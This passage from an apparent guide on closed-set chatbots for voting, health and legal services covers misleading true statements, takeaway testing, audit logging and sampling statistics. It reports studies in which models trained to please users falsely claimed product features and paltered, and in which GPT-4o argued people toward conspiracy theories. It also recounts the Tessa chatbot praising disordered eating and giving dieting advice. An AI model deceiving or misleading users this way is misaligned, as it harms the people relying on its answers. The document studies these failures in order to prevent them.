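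The buyers were less forgiving. In later experiments in the same paper, people who discovered they had been misled with true statements judged the person responsible about as harshly as a liar, and more harshly if the statement was a reply to a direct question. Nearly everything a chatbot shows is such a reply. An organisation that defends itself by saying every statement was accurate should therefore not expect much sympathy, although people may judge an accident less harshly than a deliberate trick.

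The paper also reports a survey of 184 executives, 52 percent of whom admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations. This figure needs more caution than the others. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* collects statements from her four co-authors about who handled the data. Three say this survey is the only study in the paper for which she was involved in collecting data, and the fourth doesn't know.

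Misleading truths can do more damage than falsehoods because more people see them. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand studied 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the US in early 2021. They measured how a sample of headlines changed people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then used those results to predict the effect of the rest. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. The researchers estimated that unflagged posts that discouraged vaccination had 46 times as much effect overall.

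The most widely seen example was a newspaper story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The headline was accurate and mentioned that officials were investigating. It left out how rare such deaths are among millions of vaccinated people, and that some people die in any two-week period. The estimates concern what people intended to do, and "unflagged" doesn't always mean true, because fact-checkers miss things. Still, fact-checkers do much the same job as the approver of a closed set, and they had nothing to correct in this headline.

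### What language models do with true facts

A closed set removes most of a language model's freedom to mislead, but the model may still choose which records to show, order them or reword them. Training can make a model more likely to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training that rewarded them for satisfying users. In one test, a shopping assistant sometimes had no information about a feature the customer wanted. In those cases, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9 percent of the time before the training and 84.5 percent of the time afterwards.

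A closed set would block that claim, because nobody would have approved it. Their finding about paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is more relevant here. The training also made it more frequent and more harmful, as when an assistant recommends a fund for its strong past returns and doesn't mention the high risk. The trained models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in current models.

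The human raters in that study agreed only slightly more than chance would predict when they judged whether answers were misleading in various ways. Their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reviewer's opinion that a set of records gives a fair impression is therefore weak evidence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o, instructed to argue for it. Participants' belief in the theory rose by an average of 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another group and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.55 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false.

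Part of the drop came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its original effect.

The restriction was only an instruction, the weakest kind of binding, and 5.9 percent of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were still false. With about 12 such claims per conversation, roughly half of conversations would contain at least one false claim if the false claims were spread evenly (1 − 0.941¹² ≈ 0.52). But belief rose by 5.12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so the remaining falsehoods probably don't explain the result. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of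 the conclusion it supports, and a closed set guarantees only local truth.

A chatbot with a closed set has far fewer facts to choose from, and nobody tells it to mislead. The 4.55 points therefore indicate what selected true statements can do when someone uses them to mislead, but they don't estimate what will happen in a voting service.

An ordinary business goal can have a milder effect. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations six facts about each of 160 decisions in areas such as healthcare and law, with three facts in favour and three against. For each decision, every configuration wrote two short summaries to help somebody decide, one with neutral instructions and one in the role of an institution with an aim, such as getting more people to enrol.

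The models rarely dropped facts, and GPT-5.4 showed no overall shift towards including favourable ones. But all 12 models placed favourable facts earlier. Across all pairings of a favourable fact with an unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first in about 4 to 17 more pairs per 100, depending on the model. All 12 also described the facts in terms that suited the institution, for example by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900".

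This is a problem for checked rephrasing, because a record that gives the cost as $8,900 arguably also supports "just $8,900". Displaying records word for word prevents the change in wording, and showing one record at a time leaves the order to the approver. It is easy to create the risk accidentally. For example, a triage team might make the danger signs less prominent by adding a line to the model's instructions about reducing unnecessary ambulance calls. Giannouris and colleagues didn't test whether readers made different decisions, so it is unknown how much harm such changes do.

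### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa began as a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. Its developers chose to use prewritten replies. In 2019 and 2020 they recruited 2,409 users, mostly through social media, and reviewed up to 52,129 of their comments. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes what went wrong.

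The team had written cheerful replies to keep users motivated. Tessa asked users what made them feel good about themselves, and suggested their humour, family or achievements. One user answered that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa sent the stored reply, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked when they had felt best about their body, recalled being underweight. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence, and proposed working towards feeling that good more often. A third user said their "healthy eating" goal was not eating, and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back.

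Each reply suited the answer its writer had expected. These users gave different answers, so the replies praised the thoughts and behaviour that the programme was meant to prevent, even though the chatbot used only approved statements.

The team removed most of the praise and added replies for negative answers. After the change, the user who planned not to eat would have received thanks for thinking about the question. That reply doesn't congratulate the user but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't address the plan either. A user could still take the omission to mean that the plan was acceptable.

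The team spent no more than 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts, which is little time for what it uncovered. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments they reviewed from March 10, 2020. That is encouraging, but the reviewers had no fixed criteria and didn't measure how often they agreed. Given how little Liang and colleagues' raters agreed, other reviewers might have found more errors.

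The chatbot Tessa appeared on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, in February 2022, according to Reddy and Reddy's *Preventing Another Tessa*. That year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. NEDA's chief executive says Cass never told the organisation about the change, while Cass's founder says the contract covered it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In March 2023 NEDA announced internally that it would close its human helpline and direct people to Tessa and its website.

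Two months later Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her weight-loss advice, including a daily calorie deficit. NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. This was mainly a failure of binding, since no expert had approved the text. But Maxwell also pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people. To someone with an eating disorder, it implies that losing weight is a sensible goal, so even an approved version would have been dangerous for them.

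Writers disagree about how restricted Tessa was. Reddy and Reddy treat it as fully scripted even in 2023, which conflicts with the founder's account of the new feature. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the early version wasn't truly rule-based, because an algorithm judged the tone of users' messages, and it cites the reply about "great qualities" as evidence. But tone detection doesn't seem to have caused that reply. The praise was a standard reply that people had written in advance, and Chan and colleagues list tone detection among their remedies for it.

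In an earlier complaint, from October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organisation, reported that Tessa had encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as chips with "healthy" ones. Many services could approve that advice, but people with eating disorders often already divide food into good and bad. Cass's founder told Michigan Public that the text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it. The text was gone soon after Ostroff reported it, but neither side has explained who approved it, which a claim record would have shown.

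## Preventing implied claims and testing what users take away

An expert who approves every claim in a set still hasn't checked what the chatbot's answers imply, because that also depends on the user's question and on which claims appear together. A set of 400 claims allows 10,667,000 different answers of one to three claims, ignoring their order. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 89,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

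Most of these combinations are useless, so a team can rule them out in advance. Suppose the claims fall into 40 topics of ten claims each, and the software may only join claims from the same topic. Each topic then allows 175 answers (10 single claims, 45 pairs and 120 triples), or 7,000 in total, which a reviewer could read in about 58 hours. Limiting answers to two claims reduces the total to 2,200, or about 18 hours of reading.

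### Writing answers that mislead less

Limiting how many claims the software can join is one of several measures that make false conclusions less likely or easier to spot. Each has a price:

| Measure | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve question-and-answer pairs | A reviewer reads each record below five real questions that led to it | 2,000 pairs for 400 records, or about 17 hours of reading |
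| Tie exceptions to the claims they qualify | "Polls close at 7 p.m., but you can still vote if you're in line by then" | 16 words instead of 5 |
| Put conditions before conclusions | "If you signed the envelope, you have until Sunday" | Users wait longer for the part they asked about |
| Forbid a bare yes or no | "You can vote, but you have to update your registration first" | A few more words, and some users may find it evasive |
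| Limit how many claims an answer may join | One claim per reply | Compound questions get half an answer unless somebody writes a combined record |
| State what the set doesn't cover | "Some people have less time to appeal, and we can't tell you whether you do" | An extra sentence, and the time to find out what is missing |

Approving pairs of questions and records catches problems that no reviewer would see in the record alone. "Most headaches go away by themselves" is a reasonable reply to "Are headaches usually serious?" but a dangerous one to "Why has my headache got worse since I fell?" The strictest version shows a record only for the types of question that a reviewer has approved it for. This reduces coverage, and the model still has to judge whether a new question belongs to an approved type.

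Tying exceptions to a claim works best when there are only one or two. Users may not finish reading a record with six. If an exception depends on something the user knows, such as whether they are pregnant, the service can ask and then show a shorter record.

Putting the condition before the conclusion protects people who stop reading early, because they won't see the conclusion without its condition. In an emergency, however, "Call an ambulance now" should come before any explanation.

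Even when each reply contains only one claim, the reviewer should read pairs of answers that people often get in the same conversation. The reviewer can find these pairs in the service's logs.

### How advertising law treats true statements

For decades, advertising regulators have judged true statements by what they convey. In a policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) said it considers an ad deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the false belief is likely to affect what they do. The FTC judges the "net impression" of the whole ad, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An expert who approves records one at a time does not assess the impression they create together.

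*Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, illustrates the standard. In the 1980s Kraft was losing customers to imitation cheese slices, so it advertised the milk in its own. In one ad, Kraft said it made each slice from five ounces of milk and added, "So they're concentrated with calcium." Both statements were true, but the FTC found that the ads implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Processing removes about 30 percent of the milk's calcium, so a slice had roughly 140 milligrams instead of 200.

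Another ad said that imitation slices use hardly any milk. The FTC found that this implied Kraft's slices had more calcium, although most imitation slices had about the same amount.

The FTC relied partly on the word "so", which linked the milk to the calcium. In checked rephrasing, a model that joins two approved claims with "so" or "because" adds a third claim, which the checker should reject unless a record supports the link.

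Kraft changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and later added small print stating that a slice had 70 percent of the calcium. The judge who first heard the case found the new wording confusing and the small print too easy to miss. Kraft also argued that its ads were literally true, but the Seventh Circuit answered that "even literally true statements can have misleading implications".

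The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* uses an ad for nasal strips that reduce snoring to show what an adequate correction looks like. The ad has to say that snoring can be a symptom of sleep apnoea, a potentially life-threatening condition that the strips don't treat. A sentence right beside the claim, in type of the same size, is likely to be enough, but fine print isn't. Online, a link isn't enough either, because people can avoid clicking it. By this standard, a chatbot that puts the exception behind a "Learn more" link hasn't adequately disclosed it.

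General disclaimers don't work much better. The makers of Listerine included a routine statement that the mouthwash didn't absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the statement didn't correct the false impression. "This information may not apply to everyone" is probably just as weak, so the notice about what a set leaves out needs to name the missing subject.

The FTC also warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may only glance at the headline. But in one contest case, it accepted the text as a correction because nobody could enter without reading the text. Similarly, a chatbot can require the user to tap "I signed the envelope" before it shows the deadline.

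These rules govern commerce, so they wouldn't normally bind a court or an election office. They are still a good standard to borrow, and stricter than checking each sentence for truth. If reasonable people could understand an ad in two ways and one is false, the advertiser is responsible for the false one.

### A takeaway test with 200 readers per group

A takeaway test asks users what they believe after reading an answer. Its model is the consumer survey, which the Seventh Circuit describes as the most convincing outside evidence of what an ad conveys. The court didn't require a survey in Kraft's case because the implied claims were clear from the ads themselves, though it found the argument for using surveys as a rule compelling. The test has seven steps:

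1. Write down the false belief that the answer might create, and decide how many misled readers would be too many.
2. Recruit people who resemble the service's users, and assign them to two groups at random.
3. Show one group a user's question and the answer, exactly as the service would display them.
4. Show the other group the same question with a control answer, which leaves out the part under suspicion.
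5. Ask both groups an open question, such as "What does this answer tell you?"
6. Ask a closed question about the false belief, with "I don't know" among the options.
7. Subtract the share of the control group that holds the false belief from the share of the test group that does.

The open question comes first because the closed one might suggest the idea to people. The open question isn't enough alone, since few people write down everything they concluded. The closed question needs a full range of options, and the FTC discounted one of Kraft's own surveys partly because it offered too few. An earlier edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* also tells US judges to check whether the questions were unbiased, whether their order affected the replies, and whether a filter question discouraged guessing.

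The control group accounts for people who already held the false belief. IMS Legal Strategies, a litigation consultancy, compares a control to a placebo in medical research and quotes the view that a survey without one is "fatally flawed".

Surveys for advertising cases ask what the ad says, not what respondents themselves believe, because advertisers are liable only for what their ads convey, as an article in the National Law Review explains. A chatbot team should instead ask what readers believe and what they would do next, because the aim of a voting service, for example, is for the ballot to arrive.

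Suppose an Arizona service puts two true claims together: "You can return your ballot by mail. The deadline for returning your ballot is 7 p.m. on Election Day." Together, they can make mailing a ballot on Election Day seem fine. The control answer contains only the first sentence. The closed question is whether a ballot mailed on the morning of Election Day will normally count if it arrives two days later.

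| | Readers | Wrongly answer "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| Control answer | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Difference | | | 24 points |

The standard error of the difference is √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200), or about 4.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, runs from about 15 to 33 points, so the second sentence clearly misleads people.

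The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it misleads a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. According to *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, a note on the health guidance by the law firm King & Spalding, 10 to 22 percent has been enough. The answer about mailing would fail at 10 percent, since even the bottom of its interval is above 10 points.

The team then tries "Your ballot must arrive by 7 p.m. on Election Day, so don't post it that day." In a new group of 200, 20 people (10 percent) get the question wrong. That is 8 points lower than in the control group (the interval is 1 to 15 points lower), so the new answer corrects a mistake that some readers already made. This difference measures the answer's effect. The team also needs the 10 percent figure, because those readers would still post their ballots too late and lose their votes, whether or not the answer caused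 the mistake.

Groups of 200 readers are too small to reliably detect rare but deadly misunderstandings. If about 10 percent of each group held a false belief, the team would need roughly 1,700 readers per group to measure the difference to within 2 points. Testing many answers also produces false alarms. Among 40 harmless answers, about one would appear to mislead people by chance, so the team should repeat a surprising result before it rewrites the record.

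Paid readers probably read more carefully than a worried person with a phone, so the test is likely to miss some harm. They may also be bad at imagining the situation. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, warns that people predict their own behaviour poorly when a hypothetical is far from their experience. Voters who have a mail ballot at home are therefore better participants than a general panel.

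### Whether a language model can flag implied claims

Testing all 400 records this way would take 160,000 responses, not counting tests of combinations. A language model could read all the answers and pick out those worth testing, if it can identify what people would infer from them.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models on 271 implicatures that linguists had checked. In short invented conversations, the best model recognised 81 percent of them and people recognised 91 percent. In excerpts from real phone conversations, the best model recognised 60 percent and people 78 percent, and every other model in the main comparison did worse than guessing.

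Several models did as well as people on sentences in which "some" suggests "not all". But two of them got a perfect score without seeing the sentences, so they may have relied on prior knowledge. In a voting service, a model with prior knowledge that people in line can still vote may fail to detect that an answer would lead a voter to conclude the opposite.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether models detect when a speaker takes back an implied meaning, as an added exception is supposed to do. On the real conversations, the best model both identified the implied meaning and adjusted to the correction in 40 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for people. So a team shouldn't rely on a model to judge whether a rewrite has removed an implied claim.

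Models can also infer implications that people don't. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) asked 12 models to choose among five possible meanings of a question, given its context. On 400 hard items, the models' accuracy ranged from 45 to 67 percent, while people averaged 88 percent. The models often chose meanings that were too strong. In one item, an older sibling offered to carry shopping for a younger one who was struggling with it, and a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren selected many of the items, which GPT-4o wrote, because people had disagreed with the intended meaning, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

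A model checks an answer better if it can compare it with everything the user might have needed to know. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news headlines and pictures that are accurate but leave out something important. Their method compares what a reader would conclude from the headline and picture with what they would conclude from the full article. A team could do the same with an answer and the statute or medical guideline behind it.

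The next table applies the rates from that study to a set of 400 records, assuming that 40 of them are misleading:

| Model | Misleading records caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Large open model | 30 | 14 |
| Reasoning version of that model | 30 | 68 |
| Small model trained for the task | 35 | 58 |

The small model finds five more misleading records than the large one, but a person has to check 49 more flagged records. At ten minutes each, that takes about eight hours, which seems worth it for triage. Results in practice would probably be worse, because Li and colleagues kept only the examples on which two other models agreed.

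Checking facts one at a time also helps detect deceptive answers. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, split the background information into single facts, weighted each by importance, and had a model check whether the answer omitted, distorted, avoided or obscured each one. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a random deceptive answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With GPT-4o, checking single facts scored 0.935, compared with 0.899 for one overall judgement. The best newer model reached 0.974.

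However, those answers came from a model under pressure to deceive. In tests with OpenAI's models, accuracy fell most when Cai and colleagues removed the check for false or distorted facts, the kind of error a closed set should already prevent. The method scored only 0.654 on 47 multi-turn conversations, so it may miss a false belief that builds up over three replies.

The checker needs the full source as well as the answer. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, gave models only the claim and some context. The models could often tell what readers would conclude but were much less reliable at working out how the message misled readers, especially if it left something out. A larger model is also the safer choice, since *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) found that larger models came closer to people's interpretations than smaller ones.

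Newer models may do better than any of these. For now, a model can help the team decide which answers to test first, but an answer it passes could still mislead people. The team should also run takeaway tests on a random sample of the answers the model passes, to see how many problems it misses.

### When readers draw different conclusions

Kraft objected that what people infer from an ad depends on their education, their experience with the product and where they see it, so five commissioners couldn't predict it. The same objection applies to a chatbot's answers. If every reader infers something different, no wording will suit them all, and fixing an answer for one group may make it worse for another.

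The Seventh Circuit replied that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely noticeable, and that regulators can identify the obvious ones. The FTC doesn't hold advertisers responsible for every odd reading. For example, a bakery can use the name "Danish pastry" even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

This answer works less well for a chatbot than for a bakery, because an emergency service can't ignore 2 percent of its readers if those readers stay at home with a heart attack. The objection is also right that corrections can backfire. Suppose "Polls close at 7 p.m." makes 100 readers in 1,000 think they should leave the line at closing time. Adding that people already in line can still vote might cut that to 10 but lead 30 others to think they can join the line after 7 p.m. Even so, the longer version misleads 40 people instead of 100. A takeaway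 test can measure both mistakes, and the team can weight them if one does more harm.

An average can also hide the fact that an answer badly misleads one group. The FTC judges an ad aimed at a specific group, such as terminally ill people, by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. A voting service should similarly report separate results for Spanish speakers and first-time voters, and recruit enough of each to make the figures meaningful.

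Unlike an advertiser, which usually shows everyone the same text, a chatbot can ask a question and choose between two approved versions of a statement, such as one for voters who have already posted their ballot and one for voters who still have it. Each version needs its own approval and test, so this is worth doing only where readers' needs really differ.

Sometimes no version of a record passes testing. The FTC advises advertisers to change or drop a claim if they can't add an effective disclosure. A team should do the same with a record that keeps misleading people, and send users who would have received it to a person who can check what they have understood.

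## Auditing whether the service keeps to its set

A takeaway test covers a few answers under test conditions. Once the service is running, somebody has to check what it shows real users. An audit needs to answer five questions, each with its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence | Can software check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the text in the approved version? | The displayed text and an archived copy of the set | Yes, for every answer, with word-for-word display |
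| Did it fit the user? | The user's question, the facts they confirmed, and an expert's own choice of record | Partly: expiry dates and recorded conditions |
| Did the service decline questions that the set can't answer? | Test questions that have no record, and a sample of real answers | Only for test questions that an expert has labelled |
| Did it answer questions that the set can answer? | Test questions that have a record, and a sample of real refusals | Only for test questions that an expert has labelled |
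| What did users take away? | Takeaway tests and follow-up calls | No |

With checked rephrasing, software can confirm only that the checker passed each draft. A person has to judge whether it should have.

The auditor should report the results separately, because one overall score can hide a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 people ask questions, and the set has a record for 900 of them:

| | Right record shown | Wrong record shown | Declined |
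|---|---|---|---|
| Set has a record (900) | 830 | 20 | 50 |
| Set has no record (100) | – | 15 | 85 |

The service handled 915 questions correctly, or 91.5 percent. All 865 texts it displayed were approved, a perfect result on the first audit question. But 35 of those texts (4 percent) didn't fit the user, and 15 of the 100 people whose question had no record were shown an irrelevant one instead of being referred. A service that declined every question would pass the first three checks, but it would be useless.

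### What the log should contain

Most of this evidence comes from the service's log. Here is an entry for an Arizona voter with a mismatched signature, two days after the November 2026 election:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation and time | Conversation 7f3a, turn 4, November 5, 2026, 9:12 a.m. |
| Question | "they say my signature doesnt match is it too late" |
| Facts the user confirmed | Returned an early ballot: yes. Signed the envelope: yes |
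| Claim identifiers | AZ-cure-mismatch-2026-11, version 2 |
| Set version | 41 |
| Displayed text | "If officials could not match the signature on your early ballot, you have until Sunday, November 8, 2026 to correct it." |
| Model version | The exact release of the model, and the version of its instructions |
| Handoff | County election office's phone number shown |

An auditor can use the identifier and set version to find the approved text, but needs the displayed text to check whether the software's lookup worked. The software should therefore log what it sent to the screen, including headings, buttons and link labels, rather than copy the text from the set a second time.

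The log also needs entries for refusals, errors and abandoned conversations. If the software records only successful answers, an auditor can't tell how many people left without one.

A log can also be incomplete or altered. To check, an auditor can send 300 questions from ordinary phones and computers, save what appears on the screen, and later look for all 300 in the log. To make later edits visible, the software can add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If somebody changes or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. This works only if the team regularly gives the latest code to an outsider, because otherwise the team could edit the log and recalculate all the codes.

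### Replaying a conversation

An auditor can replay the Arizona entry in six steps:

1. Load version 41 of the set from an archive that the team can't edit.
2. Find the record, and check that somebody had approved it and that it hadn't expired at 9:12 a.m. on November 5.
3. Compare the stored text with the displayed text, character by character.
4. Check that the facts the user confirmed satisfy every applicability condition.
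5. Give the same question and facts to the same model several times, and see which record it picks.
6. Ask an expert to pick a record for the question before they see the service's choice.

Software can run the first four steps on every entry each night. A single mismatch in step 3 means the binding has failed, so the team should investigate it immediately.

Step 5 shows how consistently the model picks the same record. If it picks the mismatched-signature record in six runs out of ten and the missing-signature record in four, the voter got the right deadline partly by luck. Auditors can't run this step once the developer retires the model, which is another reason to log the identifiers rather than rely on reproducing them.

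Step 6 takes the most resources. Its order matters because an expert who sees the service's choice first may accept a record that is merely reasonable. The expert also sees only what the voter typed and tapped. If the voter wrongly said they had signed the envelope, the replay will show no error, and only a follow-up call could reveal the mistake.

### Health and legal conversations

The user's question is the most useful field for an auditor, but it is also the most dangerous to keep. People tell a health service about pregnancies and overdoses, and a legal service about debts, violence or their immigration status. A message can identify someone even without a name, for example if it mentions a rare illness and a small town.

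Geneva University Hospitals run a chatbot called confIAnce that gives the public general information about common illnesses. It uses RAG, so its answers aren't limited to a closed set. In *Chatbots in medicine*, Nehme, Schneider and colleagues describe it as completely anonymous, with no sign-in and no collection of personally identifiable information. A staff member still regularly reviews users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and the team looks for recurring questions that the knowledge base doesn't cover. This is a good arrangement, but users' anonymity depends partly on what they type.

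A team can reduce the risk by storing each question separately from the rest of its entry. It might keep the identifiers, versions and displayed text for several years but delete the questions after 90 days. Before deleting them, it would draw a random sample for experts to review and keep their verdicts. The chain of codes should cover a coded form of each question rather than its text, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain.

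The remaining fields can still reveal health information, such as the fact that a particular phone received the "call an ambulance" record for chest pain. Removing details from the question can also prevent a proper audit. If software deletes the date from "Dad died on the 3rd", nobody can check whether the service calculated the waiting period correctly. The software should replace names and addresses but keep the facts that determine which record applies.

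Asking users for permission is fair to them, but it can bias the sample. If only 30 percent agree and the most frightened users tend to refuse, the audit will mostly show how the service treats calmer people.

Under the EU's data protection law, as Nehme and colleagues summarise it, organisations must collect no more data than they need, let people see and erase their data, and report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. Legal conversations carry an extra risk because the user often has an opponent, such as a landlord or prosecutor. That opponent might be able to demand the log, because the confidentiality that protects conversations with a lawyer may not cover a court's chatbot. In the US, public-records laws may also apply to logs kept by a court or election office. A team should get legal advice on this before launch, and tell users what it keeps before they type anything.

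### What a clean sample can show

Since experts can't read everything, they have to generalise from a sample. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is where the rule of three comes from. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

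| Answers checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,207 | 0.14% |

The first row is the size of the shortened test for AVA, Alaska's probate chatbot, which has 16 questions. A chatbot that fails one user in six could still answer all 16 correctly. The last row is the number of generated texts that reviewers checked after the Woebot trial. None of those texts broke the trial's rules.

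If the sample contains a failure, the team doesn't have to start again. The limit becomes about 4.7 ÷ *n* with one failure and about 6.3 ÷ *n* with two. One failure in 2,207 answers would therefore put the rate below about 0.21 percent.

Even the 17 percent limit would apply only if the 16 questions were a random sample of what users ask, and AVA's team chose them by hand. Suppose a service handles familiar questions perfectly but fails half of the unusual ones, which make up 5 percent of the total. Its true failure rate is 2.5 percent, but a team that tests only familiar questions will find no failures, whether it asks 16 or 1,600. A list of unusually hard questions, by contrast, makes the service look worse than it is. The arithmetic gives no valid limit on the failure rate in either case, because it assumes that every user's question was equally likely to be chosen.

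Before the Woebot trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a name, a mental-health history and three negative thoughts, and saw no violations. Hand-picked tests like these are the best way to check for rare dangers that a random sample would probably miss. But we can't tell from these 42 conversations how often the chatbot would fail with real people.

#### Answers from the same user

The 2,207 texts in the Woebot trial went to 81 people, about 27 each. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so an auditor learns less from a second reply to the same user than from a reply to someone else. Campellone and colleagues found four replies that they considered undesirable although no rule prohibited them. Three of the four came from a single session, in which the user wrote in Spanish and the chatbot answered in Spanish.

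In a closed set with no approved Spanish text, that would be three breaches of the binding, all with the same cause, even though many people would call it good service.

Statisticians allow for this with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if a failure for one user says nothing about that user's other replies, and 1 if each user's replies either all fail or all pass. With an average of *m* replies per user, the sample is worth roughly this many independent replies:

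effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

For a correlation of 0.05, that is 2,207 ÷ (1 + 26.2 × 0.05), or about 955.

| Correlation within a user | Effective sample | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.05 | 955 | 0.31% |
| 0.2 | 353 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

The 0.05 is an assumption, because the team can't tell from a sample with no failures whether failures cluster. The team has to take a figure from a similar service or show results for several figures. The formula also assumes that everyone wrote about equally often. If a few people wrote most of the messages, the effective sample is even smaller.

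Counting users is simpler and requires no guess about the correlation between answers from the same user. None of the 81 users received a reply that broke the rules, so the share of similar users who would receive one in two weeks is probably below 3.7 percent. An auditor who can choose the sample should take one answer from each of 300 people, which gives an upper limit of 1 percent if none of the answers breaks the rules. If the 300 answers came from 11 people with about 27 each, the limit would be about 2.3 percent at a correlation of 0.05.

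#### Emergencies are a small part of a random sample

In the triage example, 50 of 1,000 users needed an ambulance. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about 15 such emergencies. Even if the service handled all 15 correctly, it could still be missing up to 18 percent of emergencies overall. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take a sample of about 300 emergencies, or about 6,000 random conversations.

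Sampling only the conversations that ended with "Call an ambulance now" leaves out everyone who needed an ambulance and was told to stay at home. The auditor should also look for emergencies among the conversations that ended with less urgent advice, perhaps by reading every one that mentions chest pain, breathing or a sudden headache. The team can report that result separately from the random sample.

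### When reviewers disagree

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. Two members of the Woebot study team reviewed each generated text, and the trial's principal investigator settled their disagreements. Two reviewers are better than one, but when failures are rare, they can agree on nearly every text and still disagree about which ones are failures.

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 1,000 answers and flag 20, but only 10 of those are the same:

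| | Second reviewer flags it | Second reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags it | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes it | 10 | 970 |

The two reviewers agree on 980 of the 1,000 answers, or 98 percent. But two people who each flagged 2 percent of the answers at random would agree on about 96 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and here it is only 0.49. The reviewers disagree about 20 of the 30 answers that at least one of them flagged.

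The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both reviewers missed. If all 30 flagged answers are real failures, each reviewer caught 10 of the other's 20, so each seems to catch about half. That implies about 40 failures in total (20 × 20 ÷ 10), of which about 10 are still undetected. The true total is higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss failures. If they catch a share *s* of failures, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). For 2,207 independent replies, catching only half would double the limit from 0.14 to 0.27 percent.

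Reviewers will agree more on "Does this record's deadline apply to this voter?" than on "Is this a good answer?", so the team should write down specific criteria. It can also slip known failures into the sample to measure how many the reviewers catch. When two experts still disagree about whether a record fits, the record may be unclear, and rewording it may help more than asking a third expert.

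### Retesting after a change

An audit that finds no violations applies only to the combination of model, instructions, search software and claim set it tested. If the service displays approved statements word for word, a new model can't change their text, but it may pick different records and decline different questions.

The team can rerun old questions from the log with both models and have experts review only the differences. Suppose it reruns 3,000 questions that experts have already reviewed:

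| Result with the new model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Picks the same record, or declines as before | 2,850 |
| Different, and better | 60 |
| Different, and worse | 30 |
| Different, but equally good or bad | 60 |

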